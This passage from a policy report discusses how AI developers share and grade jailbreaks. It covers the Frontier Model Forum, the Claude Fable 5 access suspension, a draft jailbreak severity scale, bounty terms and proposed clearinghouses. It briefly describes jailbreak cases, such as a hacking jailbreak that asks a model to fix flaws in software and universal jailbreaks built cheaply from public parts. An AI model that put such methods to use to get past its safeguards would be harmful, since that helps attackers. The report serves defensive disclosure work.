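The Forum says that sharing has helped its members improve their safeguards, and in May 2026 it called the first year's results promising. It has not published how many jailbreaks members exchanged, how long members took to fix them, or how often the jailbreaks worked before and after the fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. Such totals would give attackers little help, so the need to keep individual jailbreaks secret is not a good reason to withhold the totals.

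### Developers outside the Forum

The Inception jailbreak worked on eight services, five of which belong to Forum members. The other three are Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral. Boko Haram's teams used Grok and DeepSeek as well as members' models, so a fix that reached every member would still have left the teams with at least two alternatives.

In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, and it was still working on this in May. In June its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that the Forum had six members, the same number as when they signed the agreement.

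Membership alone does not explain how well a model is protected. In FAR.AI's July 2026 test, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the two strongest models came from members, but the two weakest came from a member (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and a non-member (Grok 4.5). The test included only one non-member, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of membership. Even a larger comparison could overstate that effect, because companies that already invest heavily in safeguards may be more willing to join.

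### The Claude Fable 5 case

Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum. But when Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government acted before the two companies had agreed on how serious the problem was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic had also reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the government's decision.

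The government's export controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It also suspended Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cybersecurity partners.

According to Anthropic, every other model it tested could write the exploit described in the Amazon report, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor.

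When Anthropic's new classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, that model had found the same flaws and written the same exploit. The fix therefore probably prevented very little misuse, while the suspension kept all users from the newer model for 19 days. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extremely strong.

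The case could discourage sharing, because a developer that reports a minor flaw in a competitor's model may now worry that the government will hear of it and shut the model down, or that a competitor will get the developer's own model shut down in the same way. But Anthropic responded by opening a reporting programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and may publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Researchers may also report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. The programme pays nothing and does not cover weapons.

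### A scale for severity

The government and Anthropic had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Software security has one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which many organisations use to decide what to fix first. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners to draft an equivalent for hacking-related jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

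The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores, called axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other tools do the same | It greatly speeds up experts |
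| Breadth | How many different attacks the technique works for | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

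Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, a developer can raise the provisional level but not lower it. A developer might raise it because no quick fix exists, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same output would score zero today because security scanners already detect the flaw.

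Judging a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools attackers already have is sensible for a single model, but could cause trouble when the jailbreak works on several. Anthropic counts weaker AI models among those existing tools. If one jailbreak gets the same help from five companies' models, and each company counts the other four jailbroken models as existing tools, all five can conclude that their own model adds nothing and that they don't need to hurry to fix it. An exchange could avoid this by scoring the jailbreak as if every other recipient had already fixed it.

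### What discoverability means for sharing

A leak can raise a jailbreak's discoverability score from zero to the maximum without any change to the jailbreak. A jailbreak that six developers hold in confidence would presumably still score zero, but every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. An exchange that shares widely should therefore set its deadlines by the score a jailbreak would have if it leaked.

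The axis also gives researchers an incentive to publish jailbreaks. Keeping a jailbreak secret lowers its score, and perhaps its priority. If the developer then does nothing, the researcher can raise the score by publishing. Developers could remove this incentive by promising a deadline for confidential reports that doesn't depend on discoverability.

Discoverability is also a poor guide to the most dangerous attackers. An expert team's secret jailbreak would score low because other attackers can't easily get it, even though such teams did 65% of the harm in the three-group example. A developer that detects one in use should treat it as urgent, even if few people know of it. The draft allows this, because a developer may raise the level when the formula underestimates the risk.

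In November 2026 the Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. If all the members adopted it, a recipient could tell at once whether a shared jailbreak needed attention that night or only within the month. Each developer now grades reports itself, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers understate severity because they like to boast that their models withstood testing.

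### Contracts that keep a jailbreak at one company

Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks is much more restrictive than its programme for hacking. All participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement likewise covers all prompts and findings.

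Stricter disclosure rules make sense for jailbreaks related to weapons, because publishing one too early could help someone build a weapon. But that risk doesn't justify withholding the jailbreak from another developer whose model has the same weakness. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers who find ordinary security flaws to send a separate report to every affected AI company.

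Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements should still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and any other developer whose models were affected. A company that already intended to share the jailbreak through the Forum would lose little from this.

### Missing and incompatible channels

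Even a researcher who has signed no agreement may struggle to warn every developer. Many researchers report a flaw to nobody, or to a single developer, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and classified flaws in incompatible ways.

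Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the person who finds a flaw has to report it to each organisation separately. Someone who reported one flaw to Anthropic, OpenAI, CERT/CC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have to fill in at least 40 required fields. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reaching a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A researcher with no prospect of payment could reasonably stop after the first report.

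Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty programme. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it said that such a programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google wants the programme to attract reports of security flaws, such as attacks that leak or alter a user's data. It asks people to report harmful answers through buttons in its products.

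Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting buttons. One let them mark an answer as unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and had no way to follow up. The other was for illegal content and came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe the jailbreak method, which is the part most worth sharing, so Google would learn of one instance and have to work out the method itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix.

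Google's argument about format has some merit, because a bounty programme pays for each separate flaw and one jailbreak technique can produce thousands of prompts. That is a reason not to pay for every report, but developers can still accept reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does in its unpaid programme for hacking-related jailbreaks.

### Liability, antitrust law and rivalry

A developer may also be legally safer if it never receives a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks could later help someone sue it for negligence. A shared exchange would make this problem worse, because a court could use the exchange's records to hold slow developers to a standard of care.

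Legislators could reduce the conflict by protecting developers from liability only if they fix a shared jailbreak within a set time. Unconditional protection would remove a reason to fix it. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and OpenAI later withdrew its support after a public backlash.

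Antitrust law is another worry, because it restricts agreements between competitors. Swapping jailbreaks is unlikely to harm customers, but conversations about safeguards could turn to which requests all the companies will refuse or when they will release their next models. The Forum says it has built legal protections against this. In June 2026, Chris Meserole still told Congress that companies needed clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law. He said they also needed to know when information they voluntarily gave a government agency might become public (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

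Rivalry between developers is harder to remove by law. A developer that shares a jailbreak of its own model reveals a weakness to its competitors, and one that shares a jailbreak of a competitor's model helps that competitor. The Forum acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part triggers a legal duty to report. That is a reason to keep the exchange separate from regulators, but the separation makes the exchange harder for outsiders to check.

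### The risk of a leak

A store of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves. If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 11% with six recipients and 33% with 20. Smaller developers probably have weaker security, so admitting them could raise the risk by more than this.

The damage from a leak depends on which jailbreaks are in the store at the time. Jailbreaks that every developer has blocked are much less dangerous, although they may still work on old copies of open-weight models and may help attackers create new variants. An exchange could send the newest and most serious jailbreaks only to developers with an affected model, and add them to the common collection once the models are fixed. A fingerprint such as Microsoft's BinaryShield may be enough for a developer that only needs to check whether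 an attack has reached its service.

Leaving small developers out also has a drawback. In FAR.AI's test, attackers could assemble universal jailbreaks from public building blocks for less than $300. Withholding these building blocks protects nobody because they are already public, so most of them could be shared with any developer that asked.

### Proposals for a central channel

Several groups have proposed a central organisation that would receive a report once and pass it to everybody affected. The table compares their proposals with existing channels.

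| Channel | Who can submit a jailbreak | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members | Other members | In use since 2025 |
| Anthropic's hacking programme | Anyone | Anthropic, though the researcher may tell others | Opened in summer 2026 |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Organisations the reporter selects, if they have agreed to accept reports | Demonstration released in July 2026 |
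| Independent clearinghouse | Vetted researchers and users | All affected developers and relevant government bodies | Proposed in August 2026 |
| US government clearinghouse | Participating companies | Several government agencies | Established on paper by a June 2026 executive order |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would check who was submitting a jailbreak, grade its severity against a common standard, and notify all the affected developers at once. An embargo would then give the developers a limited time to fix it before the researcher could publish. Developers would jointly pay for researchers' rewards, and the clearinghouse would host shared data for training classifiers.

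An embargo puts pressure on slow developers, but a fixed date does not suit open-weight models. If a jailbreak affects an open-weight model, it would be safer to disclose that the jailbreak exists and how each developer responded, but keep the prompt secret indefinitely. The researcher would still get credit, and the public would learn which companies had acted.

FLARE-AI, built by researchers at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, is further along but does less. The reporter fills in six required fields, and FLARE-AI turns the answers into a standard report that other organisations' software can read. It then suggests recipients for the reporter to choose from. When Zhu and colleagues released it on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Longpre and colleagues had consulted staff from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but nobody from SpaceXAI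 or a Chinese developer.

CERT/CC, which handled the Inception report, is one of the connected organisations. Its staff and a related AI security team review each report from FLARE-AI and contact the affected companies when this seems warranted. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how they can also assign a CVE number, a catalogue entry that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. CVE numbers work well for a mistake in a particular version of a program, but a jailbreak technique has no such clear boundary, so two teams could easily give separate numbers to two wordings of the same idea.

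CERT/CC cannot make a company respond, and its public record of the Inception case contained only one reply, from DeepSeek. The low response is discouraging, but DeepSeek's reply suggests that a neutral body can reach Chinese developers, which may be harder for an American industry group or government agency.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part, to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, and to let officials test the resulting fixes. A jailbreak that helps with biological weapons may not belong in a cybersecurity clearinghouse, so it might need a separate route, perhaps through CAISI.

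Developers will probably share more with the government if they can predict how it will react. The Claude Fable 5 case gave them little reason to think they can. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has since announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI capabilities but is not publishing it. A published severity scale, with the government's likely response at each level, would help more than another reporting address.

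Meserole argues that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. That is probably right for exchanges between the Forum's six members, but the Forum's agreement gives outside researchers no way to take part and leaves out several developers whose models attackers use. CERT/CC already does similar work for software, so the quickest way to fill those gaps may be to give it more staff and persuade developers to answer its messages.

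### Measuring whether sharing works

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long the developer takes to fix them. Time to fix is the most useful of these for judging an exchange, as long as it is measured from when each developer receives the jailbreak to when an independent tester confirms the fix. A developer's own announcement of a fix would be weaker evidence.

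Time to fix can be misleading if a developer counts a jailbreak as fixed once the exact prompt is blocked. Suppose two developers receive a jailbreak that attackers would otherwise use evenly over 60 days, and that attackers switch to reworded versions as soon as the original fails. One developer blocks the original after two days, but rewordings still succeed 60% as often as the original did. The other takes ten days to build a classifier that cuts this to 5%. The faster developer prevents 39% of the misuse and the slower one prevents 79%. The tester therefore has to try variants that no developer has seen.

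Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests the safeguards of 54 models, could provide a further check. Gray Swan keeps the test prompts private so that developers can't train on them. If shared jailbreaks stopped working on members' models but Gray Swan's private prompts worked as often as before, members would be blocking only the specific jailbreaks they had received.

Safeguards also improve for reasons unrelated to sharing, so the exchange needs a comparison group. For each low-severity jailbreak, it could tell a random half of the members immediately and the rest a week later. With 40 jailbreaks and six members, this would give 120 cases with an early warning and 120 without. If developers fixed 60% of jailbreaks within the week when warned immediately and 20% when not, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Delaying warnings about serious jailbreaks would be hard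 to justify, so the result might not apply to them.

These figures would not show what blocked attackers did next. With suitable privacy protections, two developers could compare banned accounts and identify some attackers who moved from one to the other. The Forum's agreement lets members share information about people who threaten their models, but it is less clear that this covers an ordinary fraudster who has lost an account.

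A simpler method, which doesn't require names, works when one developer installs a fix several days before another. The second developer can watch for a rise in attempts that use the same technique. If the fix leads people to abandon 200 attempts a day on the first developer's model, and attempts on the second developer's model rise from 100 to 130 a day, about 15% of the abandoned attempts have probably moved there. Neither company's figures would include attempts that moved to a private copy of an open-weight model.
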